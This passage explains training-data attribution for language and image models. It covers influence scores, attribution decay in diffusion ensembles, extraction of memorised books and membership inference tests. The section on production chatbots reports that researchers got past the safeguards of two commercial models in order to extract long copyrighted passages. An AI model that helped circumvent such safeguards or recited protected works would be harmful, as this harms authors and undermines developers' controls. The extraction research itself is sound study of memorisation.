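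Keyword search also found the right text more often than TrackStar in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, the 2024 study that introduced TrackStar. The study used an 8-billion-parameter model and searched its entire training set of 365 million passages, or 160 billion tokens. For each of 5,415 facts, the researchers checked whether any of the ten top-ranked passages stated the fact. At least one did for 84.5% of facts with BM25, the keyword search method, and for 51.5% with TrackStar. The researchers then trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage. TrackStar's passages, however, raised the probability of the right answer about two and a half times as much as BM25's.

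This second test favours gradient methods, because a gradient score approximates the effect of one extra training step. It does not show what the model would have been like without the passage. Still, it identified influential passages that no reader would have picked. For the statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was a biography of a California professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have been guessing a place of death from an Ethiopian name. For Cadillac's origin in Detroit, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics, a result the researchers attributed to noise.

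In the same study, TRAK was much worse at finding the right sentence when there were more candidates. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 with 300 candidates and 0.001 with 19.6 million. (Each fact scores 1 if the first correct sentence is at the top of the list, ½ if it is second, and so on, and the scores are averaged.) Much of the drop came from details of how TRAK computes and scales its gradients, which the small test had not exposed.

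Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied two commercial Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Scoring the whole training set for one question would have taken about as much computation as the original training, so they used EK-FAC to rank a sample of five million documents. The top 500 documents contained the answer to 55% of factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. The researchers attribute the difference to the larger model being asked more obscure questions, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened. A document stating such a fact may not have been in the sample.

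For arithmetic and algebra questions, the answers almost never appeared in the top 500, even when they were elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents tended to show a method. For questions about the slope of a line, they included code and textbook passages that calculate slopes from other numbers. The same documents tended to be influential for many questions of that type, and each typically had less influence than documents did for factual questions. If that holds beyond simple mathematics, it will often be impossible to say which document a piece of reasoning came from, even with accurate scores.

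Keyword search does well partly because the test questions share words with the passages that answer them. For example, a question about Carleton College and the passage that answers it will both contain "Carleton College". *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that paraphrases text to reduce such overlaps. It compares attribution methods on three tasks: choosing training data, filtering out toxic examples and tracing facts. No method was best at all three, and in some applications a simpler tool that does no attribution was as good or better.

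### Invented encyclopedia articles

Researchers can also know the right source by training a model on invented facts. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and events that do not exist. They further trained nine existing models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters each, on these articles and on rewritten versions of them. They then asked each model short questions about the articles and tried to find the source of each answer. The candidate sources included decoys, which kept an article's topic and much of its wording but left out the facts needed for the answer.

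The team's best method is a small neural network trained on examples of answers paired with their sources. Its inputs are text features and the internal activity of the model under study. It learns to score an answer's true source above the decoys, and the test used articles that were not among its examples. The measure was Recall@10, the percentage of answers for which a correct source was among the top ten. The researchers also reworded the questions to disguise what they were asking:

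| Form of the question | Best search method | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| Unrelated words substituted for many content words | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Wrapped in a role-play scenario | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0 | 17.7 |

Microsoft's summary of DataDignity gives an average of 52.2 for the ranker and 35.0 for the best of seven search methods. The full paper compares eleven search methods, with a best average of 37.3. For nearly half of the answers, the ranker puts no correct source in its top ten, even though it chooses from only a few thousand articles that always include the true source. The ranker also needs examples with known sources, which a developer can get by planting invented documents but which nobody has for the ordinary web pages in a training set.

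Li and colleagues write that a high rank is "not a definitive causal claim". The ranker learns which documents fit an answer, but does not estimate what the model would have output without them. Every model was also trained on several versions of each article, and the test counts the original, a paraphrase or a rewrite as correct. If a model learned a fact mainly from the paraphrase, a ranker that returned the original would still be scored as correct, even though removing the original might not have changed the answer. The researchers therefore recommend using the ranker to give a human auditor a few documents to read, and advise against using it to assign legal responsibility automatically.

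### Repetition and decoys

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (October 2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues changed one feature of the training data at a time to see what makes attribution fail. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on invented functions that always return the same value and on invented rules for sorting objects into queues. Each fact appeared in N differently worded documents. The score was the share of those N documents that ranked in the top N.

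On the functions, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 when each fact had one document to below 0.1 when it had fifty, while EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The team then added decoy documents that had the format of the test question but described an irrelevant function. TRAK's recall dropped to almost zero and EK-FAC's fell again. No other gradient method exceeded 0.35 even without decoys, and no gradient method, including TRAK and EK-FAC, exceeded 0.32 on the sorting rules. BM25 did well throughout because the made-up function names and rule words identified the documents.

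Some decline with repetition is expected because each document's leave-one-out effect is small, as with the forty reposts of Holt's article. But Yu and colleagues found that much of the information was still in the gradients and that the usual way of scoring hid it. For a token with probability p, the gradient of the ordinary loss, −log p, contains the factor (1 − p), as does TRAK's formula. Another loss, the negative log-odds −log[p/(1 − p)], has the same gradient without that factor. If the model gives the crucial word a probability of 0.99, the ordinary gradient is only 1% as large as the alternative. The document's score also averages over all its tokens, so the few that state the fact have little effect on it.

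The team therefore switched to the negative log-odds as the loss and averaged the scores of only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with decoys, simple gradient similarity had a recall of 0.01. The new loss alone raised recall to 0.35, token selection alone raised it to 0.30, and the two together raised it to 1.00. Across six methods, the combination raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

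They also tried the new loss on an existing fact-tracing benchmark, where they removed the top-ranked documents and retrained. When they removed the most documents, accuracy fell by 40% if TRAK chose them using the new loss, compared with 8% if it used its standard score. This test is better evidence than recall because it measures an effect on the model. However, keeping only the top tokens made little difference on this benchmark. The best number of tokens to keep also varied between tasks, and in practice there would be no known answers to tune it on. Yu and colleagues advise caution in using existing methods for copyright or credit.

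### Disagreement between methods

The choice of method matters more when methods give different rankings. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) compared twelve methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, text similarity as judged by a separate model, or shared words. The comparison covered 35 fine-tuned models and 1,000 training documents for each.

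Rankings from different families of methods had little in common, and the correlation between gradient methods and text-similarity methods was negligible. An easier test was whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method ranked higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family. Across families, it passed 65% only between shared-word and text-similarity methods. Even these figures overstate the agreement, because the test fits a separate weight for each query and the weight can be negative, so a method that ranked the documents in exactly the reverse order would score 100%.

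Li, Zhao and colleagues show in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (September 2026) that accurate influence methods can disagree because they measure different things. They used a classifier of clothing photographs simple enough for influence to be calculated exactly, and varied three choices: how to measure the model's behaviour, what to do to the training example, and how the model then adjusts. Measuring the loss on a query gave a significantly different ranking from measuring the raw score of its label. Removing an example gave a different ranking from increasing its weight. The effect of one more training step, which gradient similarity estimates, was almost uncorrelated with the effect of fully re-optimising the model, which the influence function estimates.

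Schoenegger and Roth warn that people acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim, even after other methods had failed to. In the invented case of the flood article, both sides could find support without falsifying anything. Dana Holt could run a keyword search, which would rank the article highly because it names the bridge and its designer. The developer could answer with a list of influential sentences containing only single mentions and datelines, none of them written by Holt.

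Trying several methods also raises the chance of getting the result one wants. Suppose a claimant tries one method from each of the four families, each method wrongly flags a text that was not a source 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance of at least one false match is then 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). With twelve independent methods it would be 46%, but methods in the same family share errors, so the true figure would be lower. A developer who wants to deny a true match has even better odds if each of the four methods finds a true source 70% of the time, because there is then a 76% chance that at least one will miss it (1 − 0.7⁴).

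The best protection is to define the claim before choosing a method. If Holt claims that the article contains the same information as the paragraph, keyword search is a reasonable tool and a reader can check the result. If Holt claims that the paragraph would have been different if the article had not been in the training set, only an estimate of that effect is relevant. Both sides could then agree on the method and all its settings before anyone sees a ranking, and measure its error rate on documents planted in the same training set.

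## When removing any one source leaves an image unchanged

Influence scores estimate the leave-one-out effect, so a more accurate score can find a source that a cruder one missed only if removing that source would noticeably change the output. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026, *Nature Communications*) report that image generators trained on enough data often have no such source. They removed every source in turn and measured the largest change that any single removal made to a generated picture. This change shrank as the training set grew, a pattern they call attribution decay.

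### Exact removal without retraining

Measuring every leave-one-out effect by retraining takes one extra training run per source, or 50,000 runs for 50,000 images. Zheng Dai and David Gifford, of MIT, avoided the retraining with a diffusion ensemble, a design that goes back to Dai (2023). The ensemble consists of many ordinary diffusion models, called components, each trained separately on its own selection of the data. At every step in generating an image, each component predicts the noise in the unfinished image, and the ensemble uses the average prediction. To remove a source's influence completely, the researchers switch off every component that trained on it and average the predictions of the rest.

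Giving each source a component of its own would need as many components as sources. Dai and Gifford need far fewer because they give each source a different combination of components. Here is a small version with four components and six sources, where 1 means that the component trains on the source:

| Source | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
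| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing A means switching off components 1 and 2, which leaves components 3 and 4. Between them, those two trained on all five other sources. The same is true of every source, because each row has exactly two 1s and no two rows are the same. Another source could disappear along with A only if both of its 1s were in A's columns, which would make its row identical to A's.

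The number of available rows grows very quickly with the number of components. If half the entries in each row are 1s, four components can handle 6 sources, ten can handle 252, and 22 can handle 705,432. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, an earlier version of the study, Dai and Gifford (2024) used 22 components for most ensembles and 24 for two.

The removal of A is exact, but it also eliminates half the components and shifts the balance among the remaining sources. In the table, F goes from half of the components to all of them, while B stays in half. These side effects probably also change the image somewhat, which would make a source look more influential than it was. They are therefore not an obvious reason to doubt a finding that sources had little influence.

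### The counterfactual radius

The researchers generated a picture y, removed source i, and generated again from the same noise and prompt. Call the new picture y₋ᵢ. The counterfactual radius of y is the largest difference that any single removal makes:

CR(y) = maxᵢ d(y, y₋ᵢ)

Dai and Gifford measured the distance d in two main ways. They compared the pictures pixel by pixel after scaling them to the same size, and they compared the pictures' content using OpenCLIP, a neural network that converts each picture into a list of numbers. A small radius means that the picture would have been nearly the same if any one source had been removed.

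They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, including handwritten digits, clothing, celebrity faces and artworks. For each ensemble, they averaged the radius over 25 to 100 generated pictures. The averages roughly followed a power law, radius ≈ c × N⁻ᵏ, where N is the number of training images and c and k are fitted constants. On logarithmic axes this law is a straight line, which accounted for 85% of the variation between ensembles in the pixel measure and 59% in the content measure (the R² values). The radius clearly declined with more training images in both measures, but training set size predicts how far a picture's content can change much less precisely than how far its pixels can.

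Each source was a single image in 16 of the ensembles, all the photographs of one person in six, and all the works of one artist in two. For all three kinds of source, the radius was significantly smaller at the largest training size than at the smallest.

The evidence is most limited for artists. It comes from comparing one model trained on 1,336 artworks with another trained on 50,000. The two sets come from different collections, so the kind of art changed along with the amount. The 2024 version lists 744 artists for the smaller set and 2,108 for the larger, or about 2 and 24 works per artist. An illustrator with thousands of pictures in a commercial training set could influence a model's output much more.

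Several further experiments tested other explanations for the decay:

- **The ensemble design.** The researchers trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models from scratch on handwritten digits. Two used full training sets of 256 and 1,024 images, and the other 1,280 each left out one image. The radius was again smaller for the larger set.
- **The shrinking share of data removed.** One image is a smaller share of a large set than of a small one. The researchers therefore divided digits at random into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, so that the share stayed the same. The radius still fell as the set grew from 256 to 8,192 images.
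- **Repetition during training.** Models trained on small sets usually saw each image more often. The decay persisted when every image got the same number of passes.
- **Lack of a prompt.** The decay also appeared in models that generate pictures from text prompts or class labels.

The 96 groups in the experiment were random, which leaves an important gap. With 256 training images, each group has two or three, and those few might well be unusual. With 8,192, each group has about 85, and a random batch that size looks much like the rest of the data. Removing a group whose images have something in common could have a different effect. In the 2024 version, Dai and Gifford treated all images of one digit as a single source, and removing them made the model draw that digit less often.

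Dai and Gifford also looked for pictures with a radius of exactly zero. These are almost impossible to find when tiny variations in shade count as changes, so they trained an ensemble on digits in pure black and white. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 stayed identical whichever source the researchers removed. According to the 2024 version, the sources in this experiment were 190 random groups of about 316 digits each. The ensemble had 20 components, each trained on about a tenth of the data instead of the usual half. Removing a group therefore switched off only two components, which made an unchanged picture more likely. The 14 digits show that a zero radius can occur, but their frequency is a poor guide to how often it occurs in full-colour pictures.

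### What happens to the nearest match

The simplest way to trace a picture is to find the training image that looks most like it. Dai and Gifford tested this by removing the source of the closest match and generating the picture again. The closest match to one picture from the model trained on 1,336 artworks was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. The picture changed significantly when Campin's works were removed. The closest match to a picture from the model trained on 50,000 artworks was a view of Castel Gandolfo by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's works left the picture largely unchanged.

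To turn such cases into an error rate, the researchers reasoned that a correct match has to depend on the matched source. If the source is gone and the new picture still has it as its closest match, the attribution was wrong. They needed a correction, however, because a match can also change by accident when the removal slightly disturbs the picture. They estimated how often this happens by removing a random source that was not the match. The false attribution rate is

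FAR = p₁ / p₂

where p₁ is the share of pictures whose match stays the same after the removal of the matched source, and p₂ is the share whose match stays the same after the removal of a random one. Suppose that the match survives for 72 of 100 pictures when the matched source is gone and for 90 of 100 when a random source is gone. The rate is then 0.72/0.90, or 80%. The formula assumes that accidental changes are equally likely for right and wrong matches.

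The rate rose with training set size in two series of 62 ensembles, one trained on digits and the other on clothing. It rose almost without interruption in both, though at different speeds. Paul Melcher, who has worked in picture licensing and visual technology for more than 20 years, writes in Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources* that the rate approaches 100%. He concludes that for models trained on tens of thousands of images, the nearest match is "almost never the actual cause".

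That conclusion depends on what counts as a cause. If the training set holds two nearly identical pictures from different sources, removing one may leave the output and its closest match unchanged. The formula then counts the match as false, even if the output is a copy of that picture. It also counts the match as false when a removal visibly alters the output but leaves it closer to the matched image than to any other. A high rate of false matches therefore means that the matched source was usually not needed to produce the match, but it may still have influenced the output.

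### Two copies of the same picture

In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai gives the argument for calling such images unattributable. If removing a piece of data doesn't change the output, Dai says, that piece did not affect it. If this is true of every piece, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any of them.

A training set with two identical copies of a picture is enough to break this argument. Suppose that a model generates a recognisable version of the picture whenever it has trained on at least one copy:

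| Copies in the training set | Output |
|---|---|
| Both | The picture |
| Only the first | The picture |
| Only the second | The picture |
| Neither | Something else |

Suppose an output comes from an image that appears twice in the training set, and removing either copy changes nothing. If no other source matters, the output has a counterfactual radius of zero and counts as unattributable, even though it clearly came from the copies. Philosophers call this overdetermination, where an effect has two causes, either of which would have been enough alone. If two fires meet and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, we still say that fire destroyed it.

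Dai and Gifford define attribution by whether the output would have been different without the source, citing the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 paper on causation. Under that definition, their narrow conclusion is right, because neither copy was necessary. Their broader statements don't fit the case of the two copies, where the output has a great deal to do with both. Their paper takes a small radius to indicate "causal independence" from any single source, and Gifford told MIT that such outputs may "have nothing to do with any individual piece of training data". The Shapley rule for sharing credit, by contrast, would give each copy half.

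A small radius can also occur when many sources each have a small effect. If a thousand photographs of lighthouses each contributed a thousandth of the total effect on a generated lighthouse, removing one would make no visible difference, but a precise enough method could still measure the small effects and add them up. Greater precision doesn't help with two copies of the same image, because removing either one alone has zero effect, and their influence appears only when both are removed.

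Dai and Gifford suspect that redundancy of this second kind explains most of the decay. They conjecture that the features a model learns are spread over many training images, so the others can make up for the loss of any one. If so, removing duplicates from a training set could make outputs easier to attribute, as it would in the example, where removing one copy makes the other necessary. They did not test this prediction. They also expect the decay to occur in other kinds of model, because redundancy is a property of the data. According to MIT's account, the question is still open for language models.

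Dai and Gifford's ensembles are poorly suited to testing pairs of sources. In the table of six sources, removing A and F would switch off all four components. Removing A and B would leave only component 4, which never trained on D, so this would remove D as well. The 2024 version lists the lack of joint removals as a limitation, and the 2026 paper says that its findings do not rule out attribution to larger groups. Every output is attributable to the training set as a whole, but Dai and Gifford leave open whether there is a useful grouping between that and a single artist.

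### Objections to the study and its coverage

Melcher's main objection is that removing one file does not remove the work from the training set. A large training set also contains reproductions, crops and descriptions of a famous painting. If a model can still draw a recognisable *Mona Lisa* after one image of it is removed, the information must have come from the other images.

Some of the press coverage overlooked this distinction. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) said that developers could remove all of Picasso's work and still get an image resembling a Picasso. That may be true, but the remaining data could include photographs of his paintings in galleries and works by his many imitators. The experiment would then show that the model can learn the style from several sources, at least some of which derive from Picasso's work.

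Dai concedes that outputs can depend on a group of works even when they do not depend on any one of them. In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Yavuz (2026) asked about a model trained without any of David Hockney's paintings. Dai called the case speculative but said that the model could still produce something like *A Bigger Splash* if traces of the painting remained elsewhere in the data. Dai also said that if developers removed every artwork, the model "obviously" would not exist.

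Melcher goes too far in the other direction by claiming that information about which images produced an output is "genuinely absent from a trained model". The study measured how outputs change when one source is removed and did not look for traces left by groups of sources. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, draws the narrower conclusion that attribution will probably fail for the models people care about and that courts will need other ways to assess copying.

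### Methods that find influential groups

Every few months, researchers report better results with newer attribution methods for diffusion models, which seems hard to reconcile with attribution decay. Dai and Gifford explain that the tests usually remove large amounts of data at once. A good example is MUCS, which Serrà, Goswami and colleagues introduced in May 2026 in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*.

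MUCS trains a copy of the model to forget the generated picture, then checks which training images the copy has become worse at predicting noise on. The copy is trained to predict noise badly on the picture, while ordinary training continues on the rest of the data so that the copy doesn't stop working altogether. Training stops when the copy does about as badly on the picture as an untrained network. MUCS then compares the original's and the copy's losses on each training image, using the same noise for both, and ranks the images by the relative increase. Without the shared noise, accuracy fell by 19% on one dataset.

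The benchmark has five steps:

1. Generate 20 pictures with the original model.
2. For each picture, list the 2% of training images that the method ranks highest.
3. Remove all the listed images together, which can be up to 40% of the training set.
4. Train a new model from scratch and generate the 20 pictures again from the same noise.
5. Compare the changes in the pictures with the changes after a random removal.

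The score is the probability that a picture regenerated after the targeted removal is less like its original than one regenerated after the random removal. A method no better than random selection scores 0.5. These are averages over four measures of image similarity, based on 120 generated pictures per dataset:

| Method | Basis of the ranking | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ArtBench-10 (artworks) | MS-COCO (captioned photographs) |
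|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Visual similarity | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| CLIP | Similarity of content | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| D-TRAK | Gradients | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| DAS | Gradients | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| MUCS | Forgetting the picture | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

MUCS is clearly better than its rivals at finding training images that matter together. But the test removes 2% of CIFAR-10, or 1,000 images, for each picture, so it doesn't show whether any particular one of them mattered. Some of the change in a picture may come from the thousands of images removed for the other 19 pictures. The top 2% from two different methods usually had less than 35% of their images in common, although several methods produced changes well above the random level. This is what one would expect if many different groups of training images support the same picture.

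Serrà and colleagues deleted a random 40% of the training images, retrained from scratch, and got pictures that were "strikingly" similar to the originals. If each picture had depended on one particular training image, about 40% of the pictures would have changed. This supports attribution decay in ordinary diffusion models with training sets of 50,000 images or more. The targeted removals show that deleting the right group of images does change the picture. Both results make sense if influence is spread over groups of training images.

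*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* tests a faster method on the same benchmark, so its scores are also about groups. Other benchmarks don't remove any training images. *Attributing How, Not Just Which* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts how many of the top-ranked training images have the right label or style. Its method tracks how the model's internal activity develops as the picture forms. When the method ranked artworks from five styles, its top ten were all correct. A search by style label would do equally well, and neither result shows whether the picture depended on any of those artworks. The method did much worse on objects. When a picture combined an object with one of the five styles, only 15% of the method's top ten showed the right object.

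### From small ensembles to commercial models

The largest training set in Dai and Gifford's study had 162,770 images. Commercial image generators train on up to about a billion, some 6,000 times as many. In the 2024 version, they extended their trend line to 100 million images and predicted an average radius too small for a viewer to notice. That is a long extrapolation from a couple of dozen small ensembles, although the random removals by Serrà and colleagues make the trend's general direction more credible.

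Averages can also hide the cases that lead to disputes. A billion images will include thousands of sunsets but perhaps only one photograph of a particular village church. An image generated from a prompt that names the church might depend on that photograph, however large the rest of the training set is. Likewise, only one article in the invented flood story named the bridge's designer.

It is also uncertain how well an ensemble represents a commercial model, in which every training image can affect every parameter. Dai and Gifford compared their ensembles with single diffusion models trained on the same data, using the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones. The scores rarely differed by much more than a factor of two, and the ensembles did relatively better with more data. But similar quality does not guarantee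 similar dependence on single images. If some components memorise a training picture, averaging their predictions with those of the components that never saw it, usually about half, could blur the copy. A single large model does no such averaging, so ensembles may understate how often one image matters.

The comparisons with retraining only partly settle this. The 1,282 retrained models show that attribution decay also occurs in ordinary models, but they were trained on at most 1,024 digits. An experiment in the 2024 version compared switching off components with retraining more closely, using 384 images. For each of 1,024 generated pictures, the researchers listed the eight training images that looked most similar and the eight whose removal changed the picture most. The two lists shared at least one image for 272 pictures when they switched off components and for 283 when they retrained,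 against about 159 expected by chance. The approaches therefore behave alike overall, but these totals do not show that they would identify the same source for a given type of picture.

Dai and Gifford acknowledge that even a model trained on a billion images sometimes reproduces one of them almost exactly, in roughly one output in a million. They also suggest that developers could guarantee an unattributable picture by generating images until one has a small enough radius. This test can fail when the training set contains duplicates, as in the example of the two copies. If the set contains forty copies of a photograph and the developer treats each file as a separate source, removing any one file would change almost nothing, so a near-perfect copy could have a tiny radius and pass.

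## Copied passages and tests of whether a work was in the training set

The case of the forty copies shows that an output can reproduce a photograph almost exactly without depending on any single file. But anyone who compares the two will conclude that the photograph was in the training set. A long, exact match with an unusual text or picture is the strongest evidence of membership in the training set. Outsiders can often collect this evidence because it requires no gradients or retraining.

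### Getting a model to recite a book

Memorisation is a model's capacity to reproduce a training item exactly or nearly so, and extraction means prompting the model to do it. The standard test uses 100 consecutive tokens of a text. The model receives the first 50, called the prefix, and the researcher checks whether it continues with the other 50, called the suffix. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how probable that continuation is:

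p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability of one suffix token, given the prefix and all the correct tokens before it. A single pass through the model gives all 50 factors, so p can be calculated without generating thousands of continuations and counting the matches. Even if every token had a probability of 90%, the whole suffix would have a probability of only about 0.5%. The team counted a suffix as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

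They ran the test on 14 models with public weights, covering the full length of 200 books and starting a new window every ten characters. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost entirely. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

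Commercial chatbots are harder to test because they have safeguards against reciting books and usually don't reveal probabilities. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They supplied a short opening from a book and then repeatedly asked for more. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that came in the right order. These are the best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

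| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest near-verbatim passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The table's results can't be used to rank the models, because the settings differed and the team had to get past the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 first. The book is also an extreme case. The team chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, but most of their experiments extracted 10% or less of a book. A small percentage can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that they extracted from Grok 3 came to about 3,700 words.

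A failed extraction is weak evidence that a book was not in the training set. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% result partly reflects its safeguards. To check for false positives, the team also tried to extract a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. None of the models could continue even its opening.

### How long and how rare a match must be

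Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Shorter matches can occur without memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after that data ended. Given 50 tokens of context, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens of 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, most of which it could not have memorised. This suggests that about a quarter of the apparent extraction would have occurred without memorisation. When the model had to reproduce 50 tokens, it succeeded on 0.74% of the training passages and only one later passage, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

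Length is not enough if the text is predictable. A model that continues "1 2 3 4" with the next fifty numbers has not revealed a source. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, give a rough formula for the false positive rate of an extraction claim:

false positive rate ≲ prompts tried / plausible continuations

A counting sequence has one plausible continuation, while the opening of a news report has very many. The formula assumes that these continuations are about equally likely, and nobody can count them, so it helps explain the rule of thumb but can't be used to calculate a figure for a court.

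A match is also weak evidence that a work was in the training set if the prompt contained the matching text, since a chatbot can repeat a sentence on request. A subtler version of this problem is central to a dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of 81 books and three commercial or open models. The study fine-tuned each model on other books, gave it plot summaries of short excerpts from a test book, and generated 100 continuations per excerpt. It reported that some models could reproduce 85–90% of a book.

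*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) argues that this figure is invalid. The study behind it counts any run of five matching words, anywhere in the book, and pools the runs from about 100 times as much text as the book contains. The summaries also give the model names, events and their order. If a summary mentions that Frodo and his companion Sam decided to go down to the marsh, a model could write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having seen the book, and the study would count those eight words as memorised. Cooper also worked on the Books3-based test of open models, the chatbot experiments and the Wikipedia experiment, so the criticism comes from a rival research group.

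The study's results support part of this objection. In 24 of its 243 results, coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no single continuation shared more than 20 consecutive words with its excerpt. Some of its other matches are convincing, including one of about 460 words. The study did not test the same procedure on books published after the models' training data ended, which would show how much coverage is possible without memorisation.

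### Which copy the words came from

A long match shows that the training set contained the matching words, but not where the developer got them. If the chatbot in the invented case recited 200 words of Dana Holt's article, the developer must have collected that text, but it may have come from one of the forty reposts rather than from the *Eastmere Courier*. For this reason, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* counts a passage as a member of the training set if the set contained anything nearly identical to it.

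Quotation causes the same problem on a larger scale. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". A model trained on the poem can complete those lines even if it was never trained on the novel. Ahmed and colleagues therefore claim only that the words they extracted were in the training set, except where they recovered nearly the entire book.

### Searching an open training set

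If a training set is public, anyone can look for the words directly. OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, introduced, matches a model's output against trillions of training tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists its main steps:

1. Split the output into tokens.
2. From the start of each word, find the longest run of tokens that also appears in the training set.
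3. Adjust the ends of each run so that it doesn't break a word.
4. Discard any run that lies inside a longer one.

The second step is fast because the tool uses a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the training set. Searching it is much like looking up a word in a dictionary. A matched run is certain to be in the training set, but it may not help identify the source. In an example about the singer Celine Dion, one run is "Born on March 30, 1968, in", which is far shorter than 37 words and could appear in many biographies.

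Small edits can also hide a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its mean reciprocal rank was about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method's. Each new name broke the match into short pieces that many other programs shared, so the true source no longer ranked first.

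Even a complete list of matches may include little from the part of an output that matters. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's answers to moral questions and found little overlap with the training data. Of the tokens that matched, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% were in its decision.

### Testing for membership without a copy

Most developers keep their training data secret, and most works are not memorised well enough to extract. Membership inference tries to detect a weaker trace. The idea was already in Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, which tested it on classifiers. A simple version has four steps:

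1. Measure the model's loss on the work. A low loss may mean that the model trained on it.
2. Measure the loss on comparison texts known to be outside the training set.
3. Set a cut-off that only a small share of the comparison texts would pass, for example 1%.
4. Conclude that the work was in the training set if its loss is below the cut-off.

The third step amounts to a ranking. With N comparison texts, the probability of a rank at least as good as the work's, if it was not in the training set, is

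(1 + number of comparison texts that do at least as well) / (N + 1)

If 9 of 999 comparison texts have a loss as low as that of Holt's article, the result is 10/1,000, or 1%. This is correct only if an article not used in training would have been equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The comparison texts must therefore resemble Holt's article in every respect that affects the loss, except membership in the training set.

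The most common mistake is to use comparison texts from a different period than the text being tested. Researchers often choose texts written after the training data ended, because the model can't have trained on them. But later articles mention new events and people, so a model may assign them lower probability even if it trained on neither set. Suppose Holt's article is from 2022 and the comparison articles are from 2026. A lower loss on Holt's article might show only that the model predicts the name of the 2022 mayor better than that of the 2026 mayor. If Holt writes about floods and the comparison articles are about football, the losses may also differ because of the topic alone.

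Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) report in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that such date differences undermined a series of apparently successful tests, which had an AUC of about 0.8. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen one from outside the training set, so guessing gives 0.5.

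To find out what a better test could do, the team trained over 4,000 language models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. Their test, LiRA, compares the examined model with 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of the same pool of texts. About half of the reference models have therefore trained on any given text. LiRA checks whether the examined model's loss on that text is more like the losses of the models that trained on it or those of the models that didn't. Choosing the training texts at random removes the problem of dates.

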